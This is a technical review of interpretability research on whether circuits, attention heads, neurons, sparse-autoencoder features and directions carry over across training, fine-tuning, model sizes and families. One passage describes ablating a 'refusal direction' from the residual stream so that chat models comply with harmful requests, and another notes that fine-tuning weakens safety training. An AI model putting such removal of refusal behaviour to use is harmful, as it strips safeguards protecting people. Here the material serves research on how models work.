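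Such fading can happen only when memorization is enough to do the task, which is often not true of ordinary text. For example, a model can't have memorized the names in a story it has never seen. The result therefore doesn't imply that large language models will lose in-context learning in general, and in Olsson's models the overall in-context learning score stayed constant after the jump. The result is more relevant to tasks that recur often in the training data. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) as evidence that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorize it. A head found early in training may still exist later but contribute much less to the task.

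### Following features with crosscoders

Features are harder to follow across checkpoints than attention heads, because a feature is usually a direction across many neurons, and that direction can rotate during training. Training a separate sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint would produce lists of features that don't match. Biderman and colleagues note that even autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different features.

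A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list of features for several checkpoints together:

1. Run every checkpoint on the same text and record the activations.
2. Combine them to compute one strength for each feature on each token, and share this strength across all the checkpoints.
3. Give each feature a separate direction for each checkpoint, and use it to rebuild that checkpoint's activations:

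rebuilt activations at checkpoint c = sum over features of (shared strength × direction at c).

Training rewards accurate reconstruction with as few active features as possible. The length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint then indicates how strongly that checkpoint represents the feature. If the length is close to zero at step 500, large at step 5,000 and close to zero again at step 100,000, the feature probably formed and later disappeared. If the length stays large but the direction changes, the model has kept the feature but encodes it differently.

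*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge et al., 2025) used crosscoders on snapshots of language models and found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, with more complex ones appearing later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit et al., 2025) compared three checkpoints at a time and estimated each feature's causal effect on a task at each checkpoint. It could identify linguistic features that emerged, persisted or disappeared.

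The causal estimate is needed because a direction's length shows only that the information is present, and the class-selective neurons show that information can be present but have little causal effect. Crosscoders can also make a weak feature seem to appear later than it did, because the pressure to use few features may shrink its direction to zero. The same pressure could merge two related features that different checkpoints use in different ways.

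### What happens after pre-training

Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, so each head keeps its position and researchers can compare the two models head by head. Prakash and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* for entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box. They found a circuit for the task in Llama-7B and tested it in versions of the model fine-tuned on other material, including arithmetic.

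The original model and its fine-tuned versions used largely the same circuit for the task. Running only this circuit in the fine-tuned models gave better performance than running the full original model. Pasting activations from a fine-tuned model into the original showed that most of the gain came from better handling of information about the correct object's position, a step the original circuit already performed.

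Jain and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion using small models and artificial tasks in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. Fine-tuning could make an ability seem to vanish, but it had usually added only a small change on top of the old mechanism, and a little further training brought the ability back. This might help explain why safety training is fragile. Biderman and colleagues describe studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the effects of safety training, as one would expect if the earlier mechanisms were still in place. But those studies measured behavior, so they don't show what happened to any circuit.

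There is decent evidence that a circuit can survive moderate fine-tuning, especially when the new training still rewards what the circuit does, but this evidence comes from few tasks and mostly from small amounts of additional training. Long reinforcement learning, which trains a model on whether its attempts at tasks succeed, can change the weights more and may reward strategies that pre-training did not. The circuit from pre-training is still a good place to start when studying such a model, but researchers would need to repeat the causal tests on the new weights before relying on it.

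## Do circuits found in small models hold in larger ones and in other families?

The IOI comparison by Tigges and colleagues stayed within Pythia and stopped at 2.8 billion parameters. Studies of larger models and other families give more varied results. Some components do the same job in nearly every model researchers have examined. In other cases, the methods work on a much larger model but explain only part of what its components do. A larger model may also do a task mainly with different components, so a result from a small model can mislead.

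### Successor heads across families

Successor heads are probably the best evidence that one kind of component recurs across model families. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) searched for them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 with a test that needs only the model's weights. Much like the copy score for name-movers, the test applies a head's output weights to a single token. Given "Monday", a head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day.

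They repeated this for eight kinds of sequence, including numbers up to 200, months and letters. A head counts as a successor head if more than half of all the tokens pass. The test is demanding because a number's successor has to outscore all the other numbers. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scored eight times as high as the second-best head.

Successor heads appear in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. GPT-2 Large has none, but GPT-2 XL, the next size up, does. Size therefore can't explain the exception, and a model can apparently manage without a successor head.

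The test shows what a head would write if it attended to a token, but not whether the model's predictions depend on that head. Gould and colleagues examined this dependence closely for one head in Pythia-1.4B, using 64 passages in which the next token continues a numbered list. In all 64, removing this head's direct contribution lowered the correct token's score more than removing any other head's.

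On ordinary text, continuing a sequence accounted for 38% of the reduction in loss that the same head provided. The head also helped to complete acronyms, copy earlier words and predict larger numbers. We don't know whether successor heads in other families have these other functions.

Gould and colleagues also tried Roman numerals, which they had left out of the original test. The best head in every Pythia model they tested, from 1B up, did well, but the best head in the original Llama-7B did not. Heads that perform similarly on the original sequences can therefore differ on a new one.

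### A partial explanation in a 70B model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the usual circuit analysis methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school and professional subjects. The model reads a question with four options, labeled A to D, and must answer with a letter.

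Only the largest Chinchilla model could answer multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the correct option. The 1B and 7B versions scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, while the 70B version scored 68%. The 7B model reached 32% when scored on the text of the options instead of their letters, so it seems to have had some of the knowledge but been unable to match an answer to its letter. The smaller models also failed on artificial questions that needed no knowledge and only asked which option matched a given word.

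#### Finding the heads

Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, Lieberum and colleagues could calculate how much each one directly raised the correct letter's score relative to the average of the four letters. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. They then pasted the outputs of all 45 from one question into a run on another question. Chinchilla mostly gave the answer to the first question, so these components carry the choice of letter.

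The most interesting of the 45 heads are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and raise that letter's score. Earlier heads, called content gatherers, appear to bring information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it to form their queries. Others among the 45 attend about equally to all four labels, or mostly to one particular letter whatever the answer.

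Direct and total effects didn't always match. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when the researchers patched them one at a time, perhaps because later components compensated for the change.

#### What the correct letter heads look for

Lieberum and colleagues next asked what information the heads use to recognize the right label. For 1,024 questions, they recorded each head's keys at the four labels and its query at the end of the prompt. They subtracted the average key and the average query, then looked for the directions in which the remainder varied most.

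Three directions captured about 65% to 80% of this variation. Reducing the queries and keys to these three directions left the heads' effect on the answer unchanged. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys formed four clusters, one for each option, and the queries pointed toward the correct option's cluster.

The number three is less informative than it may seem, because four points, one for each option, never need more than three dimensions when measured from their common average. The compression shows that the heads don't use most of the other information at these positions, but it doesn't establish whether a cluster represents "the second option" or "the letter B", since the second option is labelled B in every ordinary question.

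To separate the two, the researchers changed the prompts:

| Change | Result with the three-direction version |
|---|---|
| Different separators between options | About the same as before |
| No introductory sentence | About the same as before |
| Random capital letters as labels | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| Labels 1 to 4 | Chinchilla itself did the task poorly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing |

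The heads seem to use both an item's place in the list and the identity of its letter, because random letters worked less well than A to D but did not fail completely. With unfamiliar labels, the heads' keys and queries still pointed in roughly the usual directions but were closer to the average, which would make the attention less selective.

So "attends to the Nth item" is a fair summary for ordinary questions but unreliable for unusual ones. Lieberum and colleagues mention options labeled "12CD" as a case where the details it omits would probably matter. An explanation meant to predict behavior in unfamiliar situations would have to include those details.

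This study analyzed a circuit in only one model, so it doesn't show that circuits differ between models, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that they do. The smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task, so they have no circuit to compare. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that only the large model has the ability because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard. If so, training a small model on many such questions could produce a circuit to compare with the large model's.

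### In-context learning in larger models

Induction heads are common at every size, but their importance for a task can change. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them with function-vector (FV) heads, which Todd and colleagues described in 2024. When a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, an FV head's output represents the task. Adding the combined output of such heads to a run without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

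To find FV heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and pasted in the average:

FV score = score of the right answer with the average pasted in − score without it.

The study scored induction heads by how much attention each head gave to the right token when a random sequence repeated, and used a different score for function vector (FV) heads. It covered seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B, four GPT-2 models and Llama-2 7B. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. The scores were still related, since the top FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

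#### Removing one kind of head and keeping the other

Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing either induction heads or function vector (FV) heads did more damage than removing random heads. But some of the induction heads also had high FV scores, so they repeated the experiment while leaving the top 2% of FV heads intact.

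In models above 1B parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector (FV) heads did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still did serious harm. The gap between the two effects grew with model size, and in Pythia-70M the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

This doesn't directly contradict *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing FV heads in models above 345M, though the difference shrank as models grew. The two measures capture different abilities. Repeated names and phrases make later text easier to predict, and induction heads are well suited to copying them, but naming the opposite of a new word requires more than copying.

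Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their results challenge strong forms of universality. Most of these models have both kinds of head, but studying only the smallest models would give the wrong idea of which heads matter for learning from examples in the larger ones.

The selection method may exaggerate the contrast between function vector (FV) heads and induction heads. FV heads were chosen for their causal effect on tasks like those in the final test, but induction heads were chosen only for where they attend. Using separate tasks for selection and testing prevents direct leakage, but FV heads still had an advantage. A fairer comparison might also select induction heads by their causal effect on copying.

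Pythia-70M also provides little evidence for the trend with size, because the top 2% of its heads is about one head, compared with about 20 in Pythia-6.9B. FV scores themselves showed no clear trend with size. They were very low in Pythia-70M and Llama-2 7B, and highest in Pythia-1B and 1.4B, whose heads are unusually wide for models of their size.

#### Do induction heads turn into FV heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many of the heads that became FV heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose, but no FV heads became induction heads.

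One explanation is that induction is a step toward learning the more complex mechanism. Another is that these heads implement both mechanisms, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The first doesn't explain why some FV heads never had high induction scores, and the second doesn't easily explain why FV heads without high induction scores also matter a lot. Suppressing induction heads during training, as Chen and colleagues did with syntactic attention, would test whether FV heads depend on them.

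These may not be the only two kinds of head involved. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1 + 1 = 3". It found heads, distinct from the FV heads, that work rather like induction heads but pass on the operation "add one" instead of a token. The same three groups of heads appeared in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, though one group was weaker and less consistent in Mistral.

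### The same tasks in three 1B models

Comparisons between sizes don't show how much families differ at one size. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on four tasks that probably require several kinds of attention head to work together: indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than, continuing a sequence, and variable binding, with prompts such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Alice lives in".

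For each task, Xu selected attention heads by where they attended, removed them by replacing their outputs with averages, and compared the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage-point change in IOI accuracy after removing each group.

| Heads removed | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
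| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The group of heads whose removal hurt accuracy most differed from model to model. In Pythia-1B, the heads that attended most selectively to the right name looked like typical name-movers, yet removing them slightly improved accuracy. Xu concludes that the method carries over between models but the circuit doesn't, and that researchers should search for the circuit again in each model.

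The advice is sensible, but the table is weaker evidence than it seems that the models use different algorithms. In the GPT-2 small account, previous-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads carry out successive steps of one procedure. The step whose removal does the most damage may just be the one with the fewest backups, and two models could follow the same steps but have backups for different ones.

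Other results in the paper fit this reading. Removing name-movers and S-inhibition heads together from Pythia-1B lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model rank the wrong name above the correct one. The drop was 20 points larger than from removing S-inhibition heads alone, so the name-movers probably do contribute, with other heads compensating when they are removed.

Accuracy also misses part of the effect in OLMoE, where removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore seem to matter in all three models. The results for previous-token heads are harder to reconcile with a shared procedure, since removing them ruined IOI performance in Pythia-1B but improved accuracy in the other two models.

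#### Heads that look right but get in the way

The clearest mismatch between what heads attend to and what they do appeared in a variable-binding task. In Pythia-1B, Xu picked the five heads that seemed to attend to the correct city earlier in the text. Removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks, and their output apparently interfered with the task.

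Leaving out attention sinks produced a better set of five heads, and removing those five lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same fix failed in OLMo 1B, where some of the sinks helped with the task and removing the filtered set barely changed accuracy. Testing heads one at a time was the only reliable way to tell which ones helped.

Xu's results for sequences don't count against successor heads, because he used a different test, and a head could pass either one and fail the other. He looked for heads that attend to the current token, while Gould and colleagues defined successor heads by what their weights do to a token.

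Xu also writes that no two of the 12 task-model combinations share the same main group of heads with an effect of similar size. But for variable binding, previous-token heads were the most important group in both OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and removing them lowered scores by 32 and 38 points, respectively. These two models have the most similar training data, so the match is plausible.

Each model in the study comes from one training run, so some of the differences could be due to the random seed. In the companion paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51M model six times to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. All six runs learned the task, each with different heads. It is unknown whether the seed also changes which kind of head matters most in a 1B model.

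### Does the type of attention matter more than size?

If model families differ even at the same size, some feature of their design may be responsible. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues that the type of attention is a better predictor than model size of how spread out a circuit is. It compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the 12 heads in each layer share two sets of keys and values.

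He mainly measured how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to destroy 80% of a model's performance. For factual recall, he tested each model both on the facts it could produce correctly and on a smaller set that every model in the family could produce correctly.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
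| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen2.5 needed fewer ablations on every task, and the number barely rose with size. Venkatesh suggests that many large models may therefore be easier to study than researchers assume, since most use grouped-query attention or something similar.

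#### What counts as one ablation

Ablation counts may not be comparable between the two families. Venkatesh attributes the concentration to shared values, since removing one shared set disrupts every head that uses it. If each ablation in Qwen2.5 does this, it disables six or seven heads, while an ablation in Pythia disables one. Six ablations could then affect up to 36 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, more than the 22 and 28 heads removed from the Pythia models of similar size.

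Shared values are a real bottleneck, but this wouldn't mean that the model has concentrated a task in fewer heads.

#### Is layer 0 a circuit or a general requirement?

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall was in layer 0, the first layer. Removing all the attention heads in that layer reduced factual accuracy by 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, removing them reduced accuracy by only 36%, and the most important head for factual recall was in layer 4. Venkatesh describes this as a phase transition between 0.5B and 1.5B.

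All later layers depend on what layer 0 writes, so removing its heads could damage almost anything the model does. Venkatesh's controls don't rule this out because they removed heads from other layers. In OLMo 1B, Xu found that removing five random heads from layer 0 lowered accuracy on sequences by 58 points on average. General damage would also explain why the bottleneck stayed the same for easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh takes as a sign of a stable circuit.

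In one contrary result, Qwen2.5-1.5B clearly preferred the wrong name in IOI after the top ablation, rather than losing its preference between the two names. But a model that could no longer parse the sentence might also prefer the wrong name, because it occurs more often. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after the same ablation would show how general the damage is.

The evidence for a sudden transition is also weak. With only one model below the supposed threshold and two above it, a gradual change would be hard to tell from a jump. The paper is also inconsistent about how many ablations it takes to disrupt factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The number is one in the results table, the same as for the larger models, but eight in the discussion of the transition.

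#### The missing induction circuit in Pythia-160M

Venkatesh reports no functional induction heads in Pythia-160M, but Tigges and colleagues identified three in the same model's IOI circuit. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads emerge in all seven of their Pythia models. Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports a small induction circuit in every model tested, including Pythia-160M, and finds that removing it damages performance.

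The difference probably comes from the test. Venkatesh gave the models random tokens in which a pair "A B" appears once and A appears again at the end. Pythia-160M did much worse on these than a uniform guess over all tokens, so it had no performance to lose when heads were ablated. But its best head still scored 0.67, compared with 0.88 in Pythia-1.4B. If this score is the share of attention on the right token, as the description of the method suggests, Pythia-160M has a head with the induction pattern but can't use it to predict the right token on this kind of text.

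Pythia's performance on IOI was also surprisingly weak. The right name led by an average of only 0.41 in Pythia-1.4B, while Xu measured a lead of 4.00 in Pythia-1B with different sentences. Removing a few heads can easily erase 80% of a lead as small as 0.41. The low IOI counts for Pythia may therefore be weak evidence about the circuit that other researchers have studied.

#### Other differences between the families

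Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Their prompts in the factual-recall test differed too, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen2.5 answering questions. Any of these differences could affect which heads matter and how easily the models fail.

The number of ablations needed also varied a lot within Pythia. Pythia-6.9B needed only four for the facts it answered correctly, but 93 for the easier set that every model in the family answered correctly. Because the choice of facts can change the result this much, a comparison between two families tested with different prompts is hard to interpret.

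To isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, researchers would have to train models that differ only in whether they use it, preferably from several seeds. They could then remove the same number of heads from each model after the attention step, where even heads that share values have separate outputs. Small models would be enough for a first test. If they showed no difference, the contrast between Pythia and Qwen2.5 would need another explanation.

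## Do neurons, features and directions hold across sizes?

A claim about what a model represents requires less similarity between models to carry over than a claim about how a model computes. For example, a model represents whether its text is in French if that information is somewhere in its activations, whichever heads or MLPs put it there. Any model that predicts French well needs this information, whatever its size or seed. Consistent with this, Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable across seeds than the heads that write to it.

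The claim becomes riskier when it also specifies how the model stores the information. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish between two models containing the same information and having individual components that specialize in the same way. Two models can easily have the first similarity without the second.

It also matters whether the claim is about a neuron or a direction. An MLP passes each neuron's value separately through a nonlinear function, so mixing the neurons together would change what the layer computes. The residual stream has no such step. Suppose we rotate every residual-stream state x by a matrix R, and rotate the matrices that read from the stream and write to it to match. A component that used to read Wx now reads

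(W Rᵀ)(R x) = W x.

If a model's residual stream is rotated and its weights are adjusted to compensate, each component gets the same input and the predictions stay the same, but every direction in the stream moves. Nothing forces two training runs to arrive at the same rotation, so a direction copied from one model may mean nothing in another, even if both represent the same things.

### Neurons in small and large models

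In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for neurons that track each of over 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations, and limited each to a set number of neurons, from 256 down to one. If a one-neuron probe works well, that neuron tracks the feature.

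On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but features differed. Facts about people and some kinds of context had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Parts of speech and compound words looked much the same at every size. Other features seemed to split as models grew. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for "capital letters" would do worse on the larger model, even though that model represents capital letters in more detail.

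Some of the average trend may come from the way the study measured it. The study reports the best score from any layer, and the 6.9B model has 32 layers while the 70M model has six. The study also used the first version of Pythia, before EleutherAI made the training settings more uniform.

Even when models of two sizes have a neuron for the same feature, they may not depend on it equally. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70M model but by 0.2% in the 6.9B model. The effect was about 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons. This is roughly what we would expect if larger models spread the same work over more neurons, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

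Many features have no dedicated neuron. In one early layer, three neurons each responded to many unrelated phrases, but in combination they picked out "social security" almost perfectly. Failing to find a matching neuron in a second model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

### Few neurons recur across seeds

In the 2024 paper, Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons across five seeds of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and looked for each neuron's best match in every other model. To see how good a match chance would produce, they also compared it with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer:

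excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture).

They called a neuron universal if this value was above 0.5, though they noted that no principled threshold exists. About 4.2% of the neurons in GPT-2 small passed, compared with 1.2% to 1.3% in GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT-2 small than to GPT-2 medium.

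The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. Universal neurons were mostly inactive but occasionally fired strongly, and their matches tended to be at similar depths. Gurnee and colleagues considered a new seed the smallest possible change to a model, so they took these percentages as a rough bound on how many neurons would survive larger changes.

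*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five seeds of GPT-2 small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% at step 100,000 to 5.7% at step 300,000, and more than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier 4.2%, because Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of models instead of to an average over four. Their persistence test also checks only whether a neuron still has a counterpart in another model, so a neuron could pass even if its meaning had changed.

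Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the universal neurons greatly changed the model's predictions, while zeroing all the others had little effect. If so, the model hardly needs 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. Zeroing universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect, but this may be general damage, like the damage from removing random layer-0 heads in OLMo 1B. I would want the experiment repeated with equal numbers of both kinds of neuron from each layer before concluding that universal neurons matter more.

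Neurons chosen for their role in a task can be less stable. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) found that a model's behavior settled during training while the neurons that produced it kept changing. It also describes two other studies. One linked 906 facts to individual neurons in OLMo-7B, and the top 1% of neurons overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart. The other examined subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M, where the number of neurons involved fell from 555 to a few dozen, most of which then persisted. How stable neurons appear therefore depends a lot on how researchers select them.

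### Two autoencoders can disagree about one model

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for features instead. Before comparing two models' features, it is worth checking whether the method finds the same features when run twice on one model.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's seed. An autoencoder's encoder detects features in the model's activations, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from those features, so each feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. For each type of direction, they matched features one to one between the two autoencoders to make the matched directions as similar as possible. They counted a feature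 as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42% of them. For autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, the share was 30%. Larger autoencoders also shared fewer features when trained on the same model, so the lower share in Llama isn't clean evidence that features are less stable in larger models.

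Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another autoencoder responded to short fragments inside longer words. A feature missing from one autoencoder may therefore still be present in the model.

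Earlier work had found less sensitivity to the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite results for GPT-2 in which over 90% of features recurred. The GPT-2 results came from smaller autoencoders of an older type, which penalizes the total activation of all features. Newer TopK autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, and Paulo and Belrose found them more sensitive to the seed. Longer training made the feature lists from different seeds more alike.

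One explanation is that the autoencoders find the same information but divide it up differently, just as two people can describe the same locations on a flat map using different pairs of axes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) similarly found that features that didn't recur individually were concentrated in low-dimensional regions of activation space that did recur. Each of these features had little effect on the model by itself. In artificial data with known features of this kind, autoencoders recovered the right region but not the individual features.

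These results mean that, as with circuit searches, a low overlap between two models is hard to interpret until researchers know how much the method's output varies between runs on a single model. Comparing regions of activation space may also work better than comparing individual features.

### The rotation problem

High overlap between features can be misleading. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained autoencoders on nine Pythia-70M models with different seeds. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart in another model with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.5. The average similarity to the best match was between 0.91 and 0.93. By this common measure, the models had learned nearly the same features.

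McCann then used the autoencoder from one model on the activations of the others and measured

explained variance = 1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the activations).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The average score across models ranged from 0.75 to −2.11. It was negative in the later layers, where the autoencoder did worse than guessing the average activation.

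His proposed fix has three steps:

1. Run two models on the same text and record their residual-stream states at the same point.
2. Find the rotation R that brings the second model's states as close as possible to the first model's.
3. Rotate the second model's states by R, and run the first model's autoencoder on the result.

This raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were also about as large as random ones. The distance of a rotation from no rotation at all is

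√(2d − 2 × trace of R),

where d is the width of the residual stream. For a random rotation the trace is close to zero, so in Pythia-70M, with d = 512, the distance should be about √1,024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99.

It makes sense that the models use different coordinates, since nothing in training favors one rotation of the residual stream over another. It is less clear whether the features match once the rotation is undone. McCann also gave an autoencoder random noise with the same average and covariance as a model's activations. For a small transformer trained on a bracket-matching task, the autoencoder reconstructed this noise with a score of 0.94 to 0.98. A high score after rotation may therefore mean only that the activations vary along the same main axes in both models.

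A better test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. Rotation raised the average correlation between activations of the same feature from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. Many features still behaved differently after rotation, with between 15% and 51% reaching a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer.

The decoder similarity of 0.91 is also puzzling, because if one model's directions are a random rotation of the other's, its decoder directions should be rotated too. The best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same weights and changed little during training. McCann trained and evaluated them on only about 66,000 tokens (256 sequences of 256 tokens), whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. Repeating the experiment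 with a different seed for each autoencoder and much longer training would test this.

Similar starting weights may have affected other comparisons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably helped another group match features between layers of Gemma 2.

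McCann is an independent researcher, and nobody has yet tested his account on large models. In a post about the preprint, *Features of SAEs are universal*, he asks for particular scrutiny of the claim that the rotations are random. He also says his account would be wrong if rotation failed to improve reconstruction between two models of 10 billion parameters or more. The noise result suggests that this test would be fairly easy to pass. A harder test would be to check whether the same features are active on the same text and whether ablating them has the same effects.

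### Directions for refusal and truth

Despite the rotation problem, researchers can find a direction with the same meaning in many models, but they have to find it separately in each one.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this for refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, and scaled the result to a direction r of length 1. They then removed this direction from the residual stream:

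new x = x − (x · r) r.

Removing the direction made the models comply with many harmful requests that they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This causal test is important because the averages of two sets of activations nearly always differ, so taking their difference would give a direction even if the models didn't use it.

The effect of removing the refusal direction varied between models. When given their default system prompt, the Llama-2 models still refused most harmful requests after the researchers removed the direction, while the Qwen models complied with most requests with or without a system prompt. There is good evidence that all 13 models have a refusal direction, but removing it from another model may not have the same effect.

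In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied a direction for truth in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They found the direction by comparing activations on true and false statements. Shifting activations along it could make a model treat a false statement as true. In larger models, the direction appeared to work across more topics and kinds of sentence. In a smaller model, a direction found using one kind of statement may track something narrower than truth, so saying that the model has a truth direction could be fair at 70B but misleading at 7B.

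McCann skipped the search when he tested the nine Pythia-70M seeds. He took directions for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one model and added them unchanged to the others, where they changed the predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original. He calls this "inverted" transfer, but his measure records only how much the predictions changed, so it can't show whether they moved in the opposite direction.

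### An order that held in Gemma 3

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether an autoencoder feature with a label such as "musical instruments" also responds to that subject in other languages and scripts. A separate language model had labeled each feature by reading examples of text that activated it. Karne repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

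He used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and converting between them changes only the script. He selected features that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and whose labels described the sentence's content. He then counted how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence. The table shows these miss rates for the deepest layer tested in each model. The same labeling model produced all the labels.

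| Version of the sentence | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded English | 5.9% | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| Original Russian | 14.1% | 13.6% | 12.9% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 49.4% | 27.9% | 22.3% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 58.2% | 37.3% | 30.3% |

The order is the same in all three models, except that English and Russian swapped places by only half a point in the earliest layer tested in the 1B model. This order matches Karne's estimate of how common each kind of text is in training data. The effect sizes changed much more. Averaged over the two scripts, features in the 27B model missed Serbian about three times as often as reworded English, while features in the 1B model missed it about nine times as often. Someone who studied only the 1B model would have predicted the order correctly but greatly overestimated the failure rate for Serbian at 27B.

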